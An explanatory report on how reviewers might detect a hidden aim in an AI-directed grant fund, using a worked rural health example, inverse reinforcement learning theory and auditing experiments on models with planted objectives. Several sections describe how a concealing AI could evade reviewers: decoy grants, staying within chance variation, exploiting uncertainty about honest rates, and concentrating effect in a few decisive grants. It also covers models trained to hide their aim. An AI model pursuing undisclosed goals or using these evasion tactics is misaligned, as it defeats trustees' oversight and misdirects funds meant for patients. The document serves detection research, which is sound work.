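# Detecting a hidden aim in the grants of an AI-directed fund

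## AI-directed funds and the problem of a hidden aim

An AI-directed fund is a grantmaking fund whose grants an AI system chooses or largely determines, even if people sign them off. Such a fund has a stated aim, which its owners have approved and published. It may also have a hidden aim, a goal that shapes the choice of grants and that the chooser does not disclose. Even if every project is worth its money, the portfolio, meaning all the grants the fund makes over a given period, can serve a purpose nobody approved. Whether reviewers could infer that purpose from the grants is an open question.

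### How a fund chooses, and where AI comes in

Most competitive grantmaking follows the same sequence. A funder publishes a call describing what it will pay for. Organisations submit proposals, and all of these, including those later rejected, make up the applicant pool. Reviewers judge the proposals, the funder makes its awards, and grantees later report on how they used the money.

Even without AI, the people who judge individual proposals are often not the people who shape the portfolio. At the US National Institutes of Health, according to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026), panels of scientists score each application on merit, and agency staff then weigh the scores against the agency's priorities when they recommend awards to the leadership. The US Justice Department for decades hired outside experts to score and rank applications, but their advice was not binding. CBS News' *DOJ to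 stop using outside experts to help vet competitive grant applicants* describes a plan to give the work to staff.

AI can play a small or large part in a fund's decisions. A system may only summarise proposals for reviewers, or it may screen out those that are ineligible or look weak. It may also rank the whole pool, or allocate the money by deciding who receives it and how much. *AI & Autonomous Funding* (Owocki, 2026) describes a similar range, from systems that give people information to models that make binding decisions with little oversight. A fund can become AI-directed well before a model makes binding decisions, because if people see only the proposals a model has shortlisted, the model has already made much of the choice.

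### How far funders have gone

Funders have reason to want help, since applications to twelve research funders rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Most still keep AI out of judging proposals. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook prepared with thirteen research funders, found funders using AI mostly for tasks around peer review, such as matching proposals to reviewers and checking eligibility. It also notes that European privacy law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), from DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, likewise reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage.

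Some funders screen proposals with AI anyway. The ‘la Caixa’ Foundation, a large charity in southern Europe, has used it on biomedical calls since 2023. The foundation receives more than 600 proposals and funds 25 to 33. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that three algorithms, trained on earlier proposals and their scores, estimate each new proposal's chance of failing. Two people then read the proposals that seem very likely to fail, and the foundation rejects a proposal only if both agree. In a pilot, this procedure marked 86 proposals for rejection, and one of them, an unusual proposal, went on to win funding.

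Ranking has been tested less. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system of AI agents that ranked a whole pool of proposals by comparing them in pairs more than a thousand times, using the method that rates chess players. The work took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual review. On more than 200 past applications, the system identified the proposals that eventually won funding about as well as generalist reviewers had. People at the organisation still review every proposal.

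Agreement was weaker in a larger test. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six models of at most 32 billion parameters score 2,267 British applications. The best model's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Individual reviewers correlated with one another at only 0.24. Larger models may well do better than those tested.

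The boldest step by an established funder came in September 2026. CRANE, a research network supported by the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that academics protested and that the network promised within two weeks to redo the review. UKRI's own plan is more cautious and starts with a trial comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with what the funder decided, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*.

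Governments have also used AI to review grants they have already made. The White House budget office is exploring a tool to flag grants that do not fit the administration's priorities, though its director told Congress that officials would still decide, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. A federal judge has ruled that the humanities grant terminations officials made with ChatGPT in 2025 were unconstitutional, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

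Full delegation remains rare, and the nearest cases are experiments. In one, Deep Funding, competing AI models help divide money among open-source software projects. Another, zooidfund, is an open platform where donors' AI agents find campaigns, assess them and pay them directly. Its founder wrote in *Practice makes perfect* that AI agents are not yet allocating development grants, that only the founder's own agents had been active on the platform so far, and that the experiment is too small to support conclusions.

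### Where a hidden aim could come from

A model can come out of training with a goal its developers never intended, because more than one goal can produce the behaviour they reward. Training on one task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) cites experiments in which training models to write insecure code made them deceptive and led them to give malicious advice in other domains. A model trained to assess grants could pick up a preference in a similar way, and its developers might never think to test for it.

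An employee or intruder who can edit the model's instructions or training examples could also deliberately tilt its choices towards a company or cause. Forethought considers whether an outsider could simply pay the AI instead, since other people or AIs might outbid its developer if modest sums can steer it. Forethought answers that the AI would have reason to suspect a test and to doubt that a stranger would pay.

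In a third case, people knowingly give the AI money. Some researchers propose paying AIs that may be misaligned, meaning that they may pursue goals their developers did not intend, in return for cooperation. An early misaligned model is too weak to seize power, and its developers will soon replace it with a stronger one whose goals may be quite different. It has little to gain by resisting and currently nothing to gain by admitting its misalignment. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests donating to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. In exchange, the AI might demonstrate its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check that the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, including a favourite cause.

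Forethought estimates what such a deal might cost. Suppose an AI's utility from *w* dollars is *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), so the first few hundred dollars matter more to it than all the billions after them. Suppose it also gives a rebellion a 50 per cent chance of success and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise. Success is worth at most 1 on this scale and failure 0, so rebelling is worth about 0.5. A promise of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about $394. Paid as a wage, that is roughly ten cents a day. This estimate depends on training AIs to have such preferences, which Forethought thinks worth trying but does not claim to have done.

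In a small precedent for AI-directed funds, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it did not want. In one version, they also offered it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. They later donated $4,000 on its behalf, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Offering the money had no more effect on the model's behaviour than offering to take its objections to Fish.

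The worry is that a misaligned AI could spend its money on a rebellion, or save it and gain influence slowly. Forethought replies that small payments would add little to the power AIs will hold anyway through their ordinary work, and that developers would vet the spending and shut down an AI that used its money suspiciously. This is persuasive for an AI paid ten cents a day, but less so for another of Forethought's examples, a far less risk-averse AI that would need about $1,000 a day. A thousand copies paid at that rate would receive $365 million a year, although Forethought suggests running fewer copies of a model that has revealed itself as misaligned.

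The reply also depends heavily on vetting. Vetting is easy when an AI openly gives its payment to animal welfare, because it has no hidden aim. It is hard when an AI names one cause and spends for another. Forethought expects payments to reveal an AI's real goals, because the AI would buy what it values. But an AI that knows people will study its purchases has a reason to choose ones that reveal little about those goals.

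### A rural health fund

A hypothetical fund has the stated aim of improving health care in rural areas. It receives 1,000 applications and makes 200 grants of $250,000 each, $50 million in all. Of the applications, 300 would build one supplier's AI into clinics. This trait is assumed to be unrelated to merit, so the 300 are on average as good as the other 700. An honest selector would fund about 60 of them (30 per cent of 200), give or take a few by chance. The AI that selects the grants has a hidden aim, to make rural clinics dependent on that supplier, and it funds more than 60. The excess is a tilt, the extent to which a portfolio favours a trait more than the stated aim would explain.

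A tilt in the grants does not by itself establish a hidden aim, because more innocent causes, such as ordinary bias, can produce the same pattern. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that algorithms trained on a funder's past awards can reproduce the faults of the system that made them. Suppose past winners wrote polished proposals, and the supplier's sales staff help clinics draft theirs. The AI then funds a clinic's scan-reading project over an equally good plan for a mobile dental van because the clinic's proposal reads better, and the supplier benefits even though its gain did not influence the choice.

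A selector can also make a mistake while being open about its reasons. For example, the AI might fund automated triage in a county where patients mostly lack transport, and explain that faster triage saves more lives than anything else in the pool. That may be a bad judgement, but the trustees can read it and overrule it.

Side effects are harder to tell apart from aims. For example, the fund pays a district hospital to digitise its records, the new system turns out to work only with the supplier's software, and six neighbouring clinics buy that software to exchange files with the hospital. Dependence on the supplier grows, as the hidden aim would require. But the AI would have made the same grant if the system had worked with every product, so the dependence is a side effect.

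Sometimes the owners have a legitimate strategy they have not published. For example, the trustees might have agreed to equip clinics with one supplier's product to get a bulk discount, and be keeping the plan private while they negotiate. A grant to install that product in a village clinic follows their instructions, but an outside reviewer would see it as part of an unexplained preference for that supplier. The trustees could explain the preference in one conversation.

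A hidden aim differs from all of these because the selector makes its choices to further a goal that it conceals from the owners. For example, if clinics could swap the supplier's software for a rival's at no cost, a selector that aimed to make them dependent on the supplier would lose its reason to favour those applications, while one that was swayed by polished prose would choose as before.

### Why checking each grant can miss the aim

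Good applications usually outnumber grants, so a selector with a hidden aim can pursue it by choosing among good applications. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applications deserve funding, and about 150 of those come from clinics that would install the supplier's AI. The selector could raise the supplier's share from 60 grants to 150 without funding a weak project, and a reviewer checking any one of these grants would find a sound plan from a deserving clinic.

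Second opinions on single grants are of limited help in detecting a hidden aim. On Yusuf's figures, human reviewers agree so little that an honest second reader would dispute many of an honest fund's choices too. A model can also give a reason for each decision, as the Stanford Impact Labs system does for every pair of proposals it compares. In the rural health fund, such explanations could all be accurate and still omit that the close calls kept going the same way.

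Human sign-off does not solve the problem if the AI has already screened the applications. Suppose the AI discards 500 of the 1,000 applications before anyone reads them, the same proportion as in the CRANE call, but only 50 of the 300 that would install the supplier's product. The remaining 500 then include 250 that would install it. Human reviewers who choose 200 on merit alone will fund about 100 of those instead of 60. Their decisions are honest, but the evidence of the bias is in the rejected applications, which they never saw.

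Four methods examine a fund's grants as a whole. Objective reconstruction infers the aim that would best explain the fund's choices, using only those choices. The comparison-portfolio method compares the fund's grants with those a different selector would have made with the same applicant pool, budget and stated aim. Effect tracing follows the consequences of several grants to see whether they lead to the same outcome, such as a region whose clinics cannot operate without a particular supplier. Anomaly detection on funding graphs searches for unusual patterns in a network of funders, grantees and people linked by payments and shared ties. No known study tests any of these methods on an AI-directed fund. The existing evidence comes from human funders and from AI systems doing other work, and it may not carry over to one.

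## What theory says choices can reveal about an aim

Economists have long tried to infer aims from the choices of shoppers, and computer scientists from those of robots and drivers. Their theorems on this concern idealised choosers, so this section applies them to a fund only by analogy.

### Whether any stable aim fits

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people value from what they choose. If a shopper could afford bundle B but bought bundle A, the shopper must value A at least as much as B. Afriat's theorem can be used to test whether purchases recorded on several occasions, along with the prices, fit some stable aim. They do exactly when the revealed preferences never form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

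Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains how to run the test. For each occasion, a computer looks for a value for the purchase and a weight on money. For any two purchases, the first may exceed the second in value by no more than the first's extra cost at the second occasion's prices, multiplied by the second occasion's weight. If such numbers exist, they also define a family of aims that would have produced every purchase.

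For example, the rural health fund might spend $10 million a year on two kinds of project. In the first year a software installation costs $250,000 and a dental van $500,000, and the fund pays for 10 installations and 15 vans. In the second year the prices swap, and it pays for 15 installations and 10 vans. In each year the other year's bundle would have cost only $8.75 million. The fund's choices therefore reveal a preference for each bundle over the other, which no stable aim that favours having more of both can explain.

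Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. An AI that steadily pursued dependence on one supplier would pass as easily as one that steadily pursued rural health, and a single portfolio always passes because there is nothing for it to contradict. Krishnamurthy also notes that the test recovers only a ranking, so any rescaling that preserves the order fits equally well. The aims that fit past grants are still useful for prediction. If next year's grants contradict all of them, the AI has changed its aim or never had a stable one.

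### Why several aims fit the same grants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, a numerical score for each situation the agent can bring about, from its behaviour. The usual model has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a fund, a state might be which clinics have which equipment, and an action might be the next grant. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

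Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem behind this. A policy π is optimal for a reward function *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(*P*_π − *P*_a)(*I* − γ*P*_π)^(−1) *R* ≥ 0.

*P*_π and *P*_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The inequality means that the agent never gains by taking action *a* once and then returning to its policy. Usually a region of reward functions satisfies these conditions. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because all actions are then equally good.

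Amin and Singh separate three sources of ambiguity. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes only the units. The one that matters for a fund is the third, in which two different aims lead to the same choices. If the supplier's software is the best on the market, an AI whose aim is healthy patients and one whose aim is dependent clinics will fund the same installations. Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove this third ambiguity by watching the agent in other environments, and that a few are enough if the observer can design them freely.

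Observing choices in more environments does not solve a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure, however flawed, that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. At the extreme, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. An AI that funds too many of the supplier's projects might therefore be skilfully making clinics dependent on the supplier or clumsily trying to improve rural health. It might even want clinics to be independent but choose the grants that do most to prevent it.

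Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot identify the agent's aim by choosing the simplest explanation, even though the backwards explanation looks contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Some empty explanations, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, are about as short as any can be, while a realistic account of the agent's biases takes more code. The observer therefore needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that they cannot get from its behaviour.

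An observer who assumes nothing about the AI can't tell from its choices alone whether they reflect a hidden aim or poor judgment, but reviewers of a fund can make some assumptions. They can test the AI on tasks where a hidden aim would give it little reason to err, such as predicting which of last year's projects finished on time. If it does well, generally poor judgment is unlikely to explain a skew in its grants. A narrow bias, such as favoring polished proposals, could still explain it.

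The assumptions can also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which a mistake about the chooser's options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inference. In a fund, those options are the applicant pool. If 400 of the 1,000 applications would install the supplier's AI, an honest selector would make about 80 such grants. Reviewers who believed the number was 300 would expect 60 and wrongly take the extra 20 as evidence of favoritism.

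### Changing what the selector chooses from

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much one set of observations leaves open about the reward function of an agent that chooses somewhat randomly. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The agent's policy gives *k* probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so it supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers. The missing *n* numbers are the values the agent places on being in each state, and whatever values an observer assumes, some reward function will fit the policy. In a fund, a selector might pay for an installation because of the patients it helps this year or because of the position it gives the supplier later, and an observer cannot tell which from the grant alone.

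Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can separate them by watching behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The observer then recovers the reward up to an added constant. The conditions are strict:

- The reward must be the same in both settings.
- The agent must choose at random in a particular way, with the probability of an action rising exponentially with its value.
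- The observer must know those probabilities and how each action changes the world.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace the requirement that the two environments be "sufficiently different" with a condition that a computer can check, based on the rank of a matrix built from both environments. They also prove that if some part of the environment changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather and the stock market do, no number of observed agents is enough to identify an unrestricted reward function. Any real fund operates in an environment with such variables. Identifying the reward is easier if the observer assumes that it is a weighted sum of a few listed features, and the fewer the features, the easier it is.

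Trustees could apply these ideas by having the AI make trial selections under different conditions, the easiest to vary being the budget. With $125 million, the fund could support all 500 deserving applications, so an honest AI and a tilted one that avoids weak projects would choose the same list. With $12.5 million, the fund could make only 50 grants, so the AI's choices would show which deserving projects it puts first.

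Reviewers can measure the preference by changing the applicant pool. Suppose the AI chooses an installation with a health benefit of 8 over a van with a benefit of 9. Something else about the installation must be worth at least 1 to it. Reviewers then improve the van in successive trials until the AI switches, which happens when the van's benefit reaches 11. The installation's additional appeal is therefore worth at most 3. If the preference vanishes when clinics can leave the supplier at no cost, the AI was likely attracted by the clinics' dependence on the supplier.

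The time horizon is harder to vary because reviewers cannot set an agent's discount factor, but they can change how long the consequences last. If every clinic in a trial returns its equipment after a year, an AI that wants long-term dependence has no reason to favour the supplier. All three variations fail, however, if the AI recognises the trial and behaves honestly until it ends. Auditors who look for planted aims face the same difficulty.

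### How much of the answer trustees need

Trustees may not need to know the aim exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same decision. For example, trustees would suspend an AI whether it wanted clinics to be dependent or the supplier to be rich.

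Trustees still need to distinguish either of these from a bias towards polished prose, perhaps by having every proposal rewritten in a standard style. The grants alone can't show that an aim is hidden, because two selectors could make identical choices for identical reasons, one openly and one in secret. Trustees also have to compare the inferred aim with what the AI told them.

When the possible aims call for different decisions, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose letting the grants go ahead costs nothing if the AI is honest and $30 million if it is building dependence, while an independent second review costs $1 million either way. The rule favours the second review. But it would favour the same review every year until someone could rule out the hidden aim,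 however innocent the grants looked. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities for the different rewards. Trustees who can estimate probabilities for the AI's possible aims, even roughly, can update them as they see more grants and use them to decide whether a review is still worth its cost.

### Weighing a hidden aim against honest selection

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an aim after seeing the grants:

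*P*(aim | grants) ∝ *P*(grants | aim) × *P*(aim).

The last term is the probability of a hidden aim before anyone looks at the grants. A natural choice is the base rate, the share of all reviewed portfolios that actually serve a hidden aim. The middle term is the probability of these grants if the selector had that aim.

Suppose 80 of the rural health fund's 200 grants would install the supplier's AI. The honest rate is 30 per cent, and reviewers guess that a selector with the hidden aim would fund such projects at a rate of 40 per cent. If each grant is an independent draw, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the hidden aim divided by its probability under honest selection, is

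(0.4/0.3)^80 × (0.6/0.7)^120 ≈ 91.

With a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds of a hidden aim start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 91 to 99, a probability of 48 per cent. The formula treats grants as independent draws, which is an approximation. Because the grants come from a pool of 1,000, the count varies slightly less, with a standard deviation of 5.8 instead of 6.5, so an honest selector is a little less likely to reach 80 than the formula implies.

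The 48 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 91 | 48% |
| Base rate of 0.1% | 91 | 8% |
| Honest rate of 35% | 2.9 | 3% |
| Hidden-aim rate anywhere between 30% and 75% | 18 | 15% |
| A bias towards polished prose, five times as common as the hidden aim, also gives a 40% rate | 91 | 14% |

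The strength of the suspicion depends most on the rate at which an honest fund would choose clinics that apply with the supplier. Those clinics might keep better records and so write slightly stronger plans, which alone could raise the rate to 35 per cent and remove nearly all the suspicion. Reviewers seldom know this rate to within five percentage points.

The guess of 40 per cent for the hidden aim also inflates the ratio, because it exactly matches the 80 grants that reviewers found. Nobody knows in advance how strongly an AI would favour its hidden aim. The AI could reach 75 per cent without funding a weak project, and spreading the guess evenly from 30 to 75 per cent cuts the ratio to 18.

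In the last row, the hidden aim and the bias predict the same number of grants, so the grants cannot shift the odds from five to one in favour of the bias.

Leaving the true aim off the list can be worse, because the result may falsely reassure reviewers. Suppose the AI is steering money to clinics owned by one investor, and 60 of the 200 grants involve the supplier. The probability that its aim is dependence on the supplier falls from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Reviewers who checked only the supplier would feel safer without having learned anything about the investor. If they instead list every trait they can think of, they risk a false alarm, because some traits will look suspicious by chance.

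### A selector that expects reviewers to look

The analysis so far assumes that the AI chooses as if nobody will study its grants. *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) considers an agent that expects to be observed and must reach its goal while keeping the observer's beliefs about that goal as wrong as possible. An AI-directed fund could disguise its aim perfectly by making every grant with the same probability as an honest selector. The likelihood ratio would then always be 1, so reviewers would learn nothing from the grants, but the AI would advance its hidden aim no further than honest selection would have.

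Any departure from the disguise leaves evidence, and larger departures leave far more. If the AI funds 66 of the supplier's projects instead of 60, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.5, even if reviewers guess its funding rate exactly. If it funds 150, the ratio can exceed 10^37.

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) considers a sender who hides a message in background noise. The amount of information that can pass undetected grows only with the square root of the length of the transmission. This suggests a similar limit on how many extra grants an AI can give to a hidden aim without detection, with chance variation in honest grantmaking as the noise. The standard deviation of that variation is about 6.5 grants in 200 and 65 in 20,000, so an AI that stays within it gains only ten times as many extra grants when the fund makes a hundred times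 as many. Spreading the extra grants over several years doesn't help the AI. Six extra grants a year for ten years bring the total to 660 out of 2,000, compared with an expected 600, and the likelihood ratio reaches about 67.

This limit holds only if reviewers know the honest rate. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024) mention in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* that the square-root law may fail when the eavesdropper is unsure what the noise normally looks like. If reviewers know only that the honest rate is between 30 and 35 per cent, the AI can take the extra five percentage points every time, and more data will not expose it. That gives it 10 extra grants in 200 and 1,000 in 20,000.

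An AI could also spend money to mislead reviewers. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways for a team to deceive an adversary who is watching it distribute resources among several locations. The team can exaggerate its interest in a decoy or keep its behaviour ambiguous. Both methods worked in a study with 320 participants. In a fund, a conspicuous run of grants to school clinics could serve as a decoy by persuading reviewers that the AI's only unusual preference was for children's health.

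How much should a deceiver spend on decoys? Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, calculated this for a small game. A Defender knows which of two sites is real and adds resources to one site at a time. An Attacker watches and crosses a four-by-four grid towards one of the sites. At the start the Attacker gives site 0 a 20 per cent chance of being real. If site 0 is real, the Defender's first allocation goes there with probability 0.71 and to the decoy with probability 0.29. If site 1 is real, the first allocation goes to site 0 with probability 0.16. An Attacker that sees site 0 receive the first allocation therefore raises its belief in that site to

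(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53.

The Defender then behaves the same way whichever site is real, so the Attacker learns nothing more. When the Attacker must choose, it has no reason to prefer either site. Across the whole game, secrecy improved the Defender's result by 19 per cent compared with a game in which both players know the real site.

Pan and colleagues also tried an Attacker that ignored the allocations and went to the site that seemed likelier at the start. It did just as well against this Defender as the Attacker that watched the allocations. But if the Defender knew that the Attacker was not watching, it could do better by putting everything into the real site. Reviewing portfolios might similarly force a careful AI to spend money on decoys, even if the reviews never exposed it. In a fund, the decoys are sound projects that serve the stated aim.

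However, hiding an aim may require little loss of performance. Krishnamurthy describes a radar that hides its aim from an enemy who applies Afriat's test. The radar alters its responses so that its true aim only barely passes the test, while keeping the loss of performance as small as possible. In simulations, small losses were enough to largely hide the aim. This result concerns one test and one kind of machine, but it is a reason not to assume that hiding an aim must greatly reduce performance.

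### Making aims diverge early

Trustees can make it harder for the AI to hide an aim by changing the conditions in which it chooses. Researchers call this goal recognition design. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes its standard measure, worst-case distinctiveness, which is the longest series of opening steps that plans for two different goals can share. The designer changes the environment to shorten that series.

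The order of a fund's decisions is easy to change. Suppose 10 of the 300 applications that involve the supplier come from district hospitals, and six clinics outside the fund copy each hospital's choice of software. The fund makes its 200 grants in four rounds of 50. If the hospitals come up in the last round, the AI can make 150 grants that fit both the stated aim and the hidden one before it has to choose between the two aims. If the hospitals come up in the first round, the AI must favour them immediately or give them up.

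Even without such changes, an agent eventually has to act on its real goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that deception is hard against an observer who sees everything, because an agent that bluffed with full success would have to end at the decoy instead of its real goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes the last deceptive point on a path, after which the agent gains nothing by bluffing and should go straight to its goal. This may be of little help with a fund, since the money may be spent and the clinics committed by then.

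### When a few grants carry the effect

The trade-off between concealment and effect is strongest when every grant matters about equally. The district hospitals matter more than other projects because clinics copy them. An honest selector would fund about 2 of the 10 hospitals and 58 of the supplier's other projects, and 72 clinics would come to depend on the supplier, including those that copy the hospitals. An AI with the hidden aim could fund all 10 hospitals and 50 other projects. That would make 120 clinics dependent with the same 60 grants, and the supplier's share would still be exactly 30 per cent.

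Reviewers who counted only the supplier's projects would become less suspicious, but those who also thought to count hospitals would have very strong evidence. An honest selector would fund all 10 only about once in 10 million tries (0.2^10).

A hidden aim is harder to detect when it needs only a single decisive grant, because even the right list does not help much. For example, a project might set the data format that every rural clinic in a state must use and leave the supplier in control of it. An honest selector that funds one application in five would have a 20 per cent chance of choosing this project, and an AI with the hidden aim would certainly choose it. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, which raises a 1 per cent suspicion to just under 5 per cent. If the project is so good that an honest selector would fund it half the time, the ratio is only 2. Further analysis of that one choice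 cannot provide more evidence, so reviewers would have to look at the grant's effects.

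## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted aim

Researchers can measure how well auditors detect hidden aims by planting one in a test system and scoring the auditors' answers against it. Most of these tests use chatbots, whose replies, like a fund's grants, can look harmless individually.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a chatbot with a planted aim. The aim involved reward models, which are AIs trained to imitate human judgement. Developers use them to score a chatbot's answers during training, so the chatbot can learn to exploit their errors.

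Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it in further training for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model began to exploit the other five as well, along with new errors that it read about in news articles during a conversation. It had therefore acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

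At first the model sometimes revealed this aim when asked. Marks and colleagues taught it that reward models penalise such disclosures, and trained it to resist questions meant to draw the aim out.

The teams knew none of this. They had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to errors in the reward model and identified more than 90 per cent of those errors.

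| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | As above, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Questions and answers only | More than 70 | Failed |

The hours given for the successful teams are the time they took to find the documents about the fictional errors, which made up 0.01 per cent of one set of training data. Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. One researcher entered a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one linked to the documents. Most of the researcher's colleagues in California were still asleep, so the organisers made them a separate team, which combined the same tool with long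 questioning.

Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers, such as "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models. The team was about to search the training data for that term when it found the same documents through the name of a fictional person.

Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, never found the aim and identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit separately.

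Reviewers who see only a list of grants have less access than team 4, because they cannot question the selector. However, one team's failure is weak evidence that these reviewers would fail too. Marks and colleagues believe that team 4 could have solved the puzzle with the access it had. The 52 behaviours also had nothing in common except their supposed scores, whereas grants that serve one supplier share a trait that reviewers can count. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), describes access to the training data as crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Outside an experiment, the training data may contain no documents that spell out the aim.

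Marks and colleagues then studied eight techniques without blinding, and the results varied widely:

- Keyword searches of the training data worked mainly for people who already knew what to look for.
- Searching by meaning did better. A query about an AI with concerning behaviours returned one of the crucial documents in 20th place.
- When researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, 11 per cent of continuations in one test mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them.
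- When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of transcripts revealed the secret. When it completed ordinary text about an AI assistant, 11.4 per cent did.
- Three techniques using sparse autoencoders all found features linked to the errors.
- Adding random noise to the model's internal activity produced revealing answers less than 1 per cent of the time.

All eight require either the training data or the ability to run the model. Searching by meaning usually failed when the query was an example of the odd behaviour rather than a description of it. A search that starts from a suspicious grant may work just as poorly.

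### Automated auditors and harder targets

Anthropic later built AI agents to do the auditing. An agent working alone solved the 2025 game in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, since the developers had also used the game to improve the agent.

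A second agent had the easier task of testing for a behaviour it was told about. In 88 per cent of runs, it built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third searched for unspecified problems and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many transcripts it flagged. Trustees would probably also find it easier to check whether an AI favours a particular supplier than to work out which supplier to suspect.

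Better concealment can defeat some of these methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. After being trained to resist interrogation, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Making it write the user's lines or complete text about an assistant no longer revealed the secret either. One internal feature still became active when the model exploited the errors, but nobody ran a new game to test whether auditors would notice it.

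Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, in which they planted 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism towards AI regulation. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two others to train the models to conceal it, which gave 56 models. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. Another AI counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

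The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second AI to generate many varied passages for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The auditor reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, but had more trouble with those that depend on the topic. In one set of models, it found the scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in 15 using each of two tools.

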